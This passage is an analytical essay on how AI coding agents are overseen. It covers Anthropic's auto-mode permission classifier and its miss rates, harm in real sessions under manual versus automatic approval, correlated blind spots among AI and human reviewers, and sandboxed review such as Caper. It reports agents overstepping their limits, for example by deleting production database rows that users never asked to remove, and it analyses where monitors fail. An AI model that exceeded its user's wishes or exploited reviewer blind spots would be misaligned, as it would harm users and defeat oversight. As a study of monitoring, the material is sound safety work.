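Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' work and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as having the user's consent. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous requests, which are a harder test than ordinary use.

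With a 0.4% false alarm rate, if one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the classifier blocks about 48 harmless actions for every dangerous one it stops. If the product asked the user about every block, users would soon learn to approve those prompts by habit too. Letting the agent try another approach before asking the user avoids most of these prompts.

Adding human approval to automated review would achieve little in the setting Anthropic tested. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers' refusals would have caught only 6 that the automated check missed. Under the earlier assumptions, adding human approval for every command would be worth the cost only if the average dangerous command did more than about $175,000 of damage.

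### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant harm such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm at least that severe that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was lower with auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

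These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode causes more harm per session. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. The published percentages would then give 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. Anthropic did not report how many sessions the system flagged in each mode.

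Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised in March that auto mode shouldn't replace careful review on high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, manual sessions would have included more of the work in which an agent can damage a production database. If the model that graded the sessions had the same blind spots as the classifier, it would also have missed some of the harm that auto mode let through.

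The comparison is still some evidence for auto mode, because it comes from real work and agrees with the tester experiment. Randomly assigning new users to a mode and examining a random sample of all their sessions would be a much better test.

### Trusting the reviewer

Automated review may move the user's trust from the agent to the reviewer, about which the user has even less evidence. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous, the reviewer misses 17% of those, and the user notices half of the misses. The user would then notice a miss about once in 118,000 commands. If an update tripled the reviewer's miss rate, they would notice one about once in 39,000 commands, and could easily fail to notice the change.

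A company can measure how often its classifier misses attacks, which its users can't do. Anthropic had the AI safety company Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In the tester experiment, the automated check also caught as many dangerous commands late in a session as early, while people caught fewer as the session went on. That consistency is an advantage, but an automated check can still miss the same kind of error every time.

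Catalini and colleagues call AI-led verification an illusion for this reason. AI review is cheap, so a company can have nearly all of an agent's work reviewed. But if the agent and reviewer share blind spots, more errors can get through while the share of work counted as verified looks stable. In the formula for the seen error rate, v approaches 100% while d is low for the errors the agent tends to make.

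*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives the arithmetic. If two systems each miss a share p of problems, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two systems each miss 10% of problems, both miss the same problem 1% of the time when their misses are independent and 5.5% of the time when the correlation is 0.5. If the correlation is 1, they miss the same 10%, so the second system catches nothing that the first one misses.

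Real models' errors are often far from independent. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) reports on two AI agents that triaged 82,332 cases, each getting a little under 20% of them wrong. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%. After a cautious rule was used to settle disagreements, 91% of the dangerous underestimates were in cases where the agents agreed. A product that called in a person only when its models disagreed would have missed those underestimates.

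Using another company's model as a reviewer only partly protects against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al.) evaluated more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that mixing model families lowered the correlation but didn't remove the shared blind spot. These studies concern questions and fixed claims, so they don't show how often a coding agent and its reviewer approve the same dangerous command.

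Human errors aren't necessarily independent of AI errors either. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. Some commands were probably hard for both the testers and the check to recognise. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes a similar overlap in breast cancer screening, where lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

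Reviewers can also fail together because they all lack the same information. For example, the same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a script it runs. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on such problems, using other companies' models in place of Anthropic's. On 682 tasks with various hidden dangers, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. On 102 tasks where the harm was inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

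Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, shows the reviewer what changed, and then keeps or reverses the result. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier, with the same agent and reviewing model, harm fell to 10.0% in the first set of tasks and 6.9% in the second. Showing the reviewer a command's effects therefore helped far more than having it read the command's text. A written specification can also give the reviewer useful information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without one, an AI reviewer checks the code against itself instead of against what the user intended.

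Caper can't take back data that has left the isolated copy, so it disconnects the copy from the network. For work that needs a connection, limiting what the agent can reach may be safer. Willison prefers such limits because he wants more independent evidence that automated review can stop malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

### Which cases justify a limit

Requiring approval for every action is hardest to justify when the user can reverse the work and would bear any loss. A programmer working on a copy of their own code can usually let the agent finish, then test the result. Reminders to run those tests might be worthwhile, but frequent approval prompts probably aren't.

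The case for limiting autonomy is much stronger when an action is irreversible or could harm someone other than the user. In those cases, the product should show people what the action would do and ask for approval rarely enough that they read each prompt. Automated review can handle routine actions first.

Long unattended tasks need safeguards other than step-by-step approval. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Agents can limit their own autonomy to some extent. Claude Code, for example, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent won't ask when it is confidently wrong. Restricting what it can access and having someone check a random sample of its finished work would protect against some of those errors.

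Driving leaves no time for most of these alternatives. At 120 km/h a car travels about 33 metres a second, so a driver can't approve each steering movement, and a review after the trip can't undo a crash. A second automated system can react quickly enough, as emergency braking does, but glare could blind both systems if they rely on the same cameras. The driver therefore has to be watching before the error occurs.

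This makes a limit tied to attention easier to justify in a car than in a coding agent. The objection about competent adults is also weaker for drivers, because an inattentive driver endangers other people and has already accepted a duty to watch by using partial automation. But a sudden lockout could hand full control to a driver who is asleep or reading a message, so the UN regulation's gentler limits, which remove the riskier manoeuvres first, are safer.
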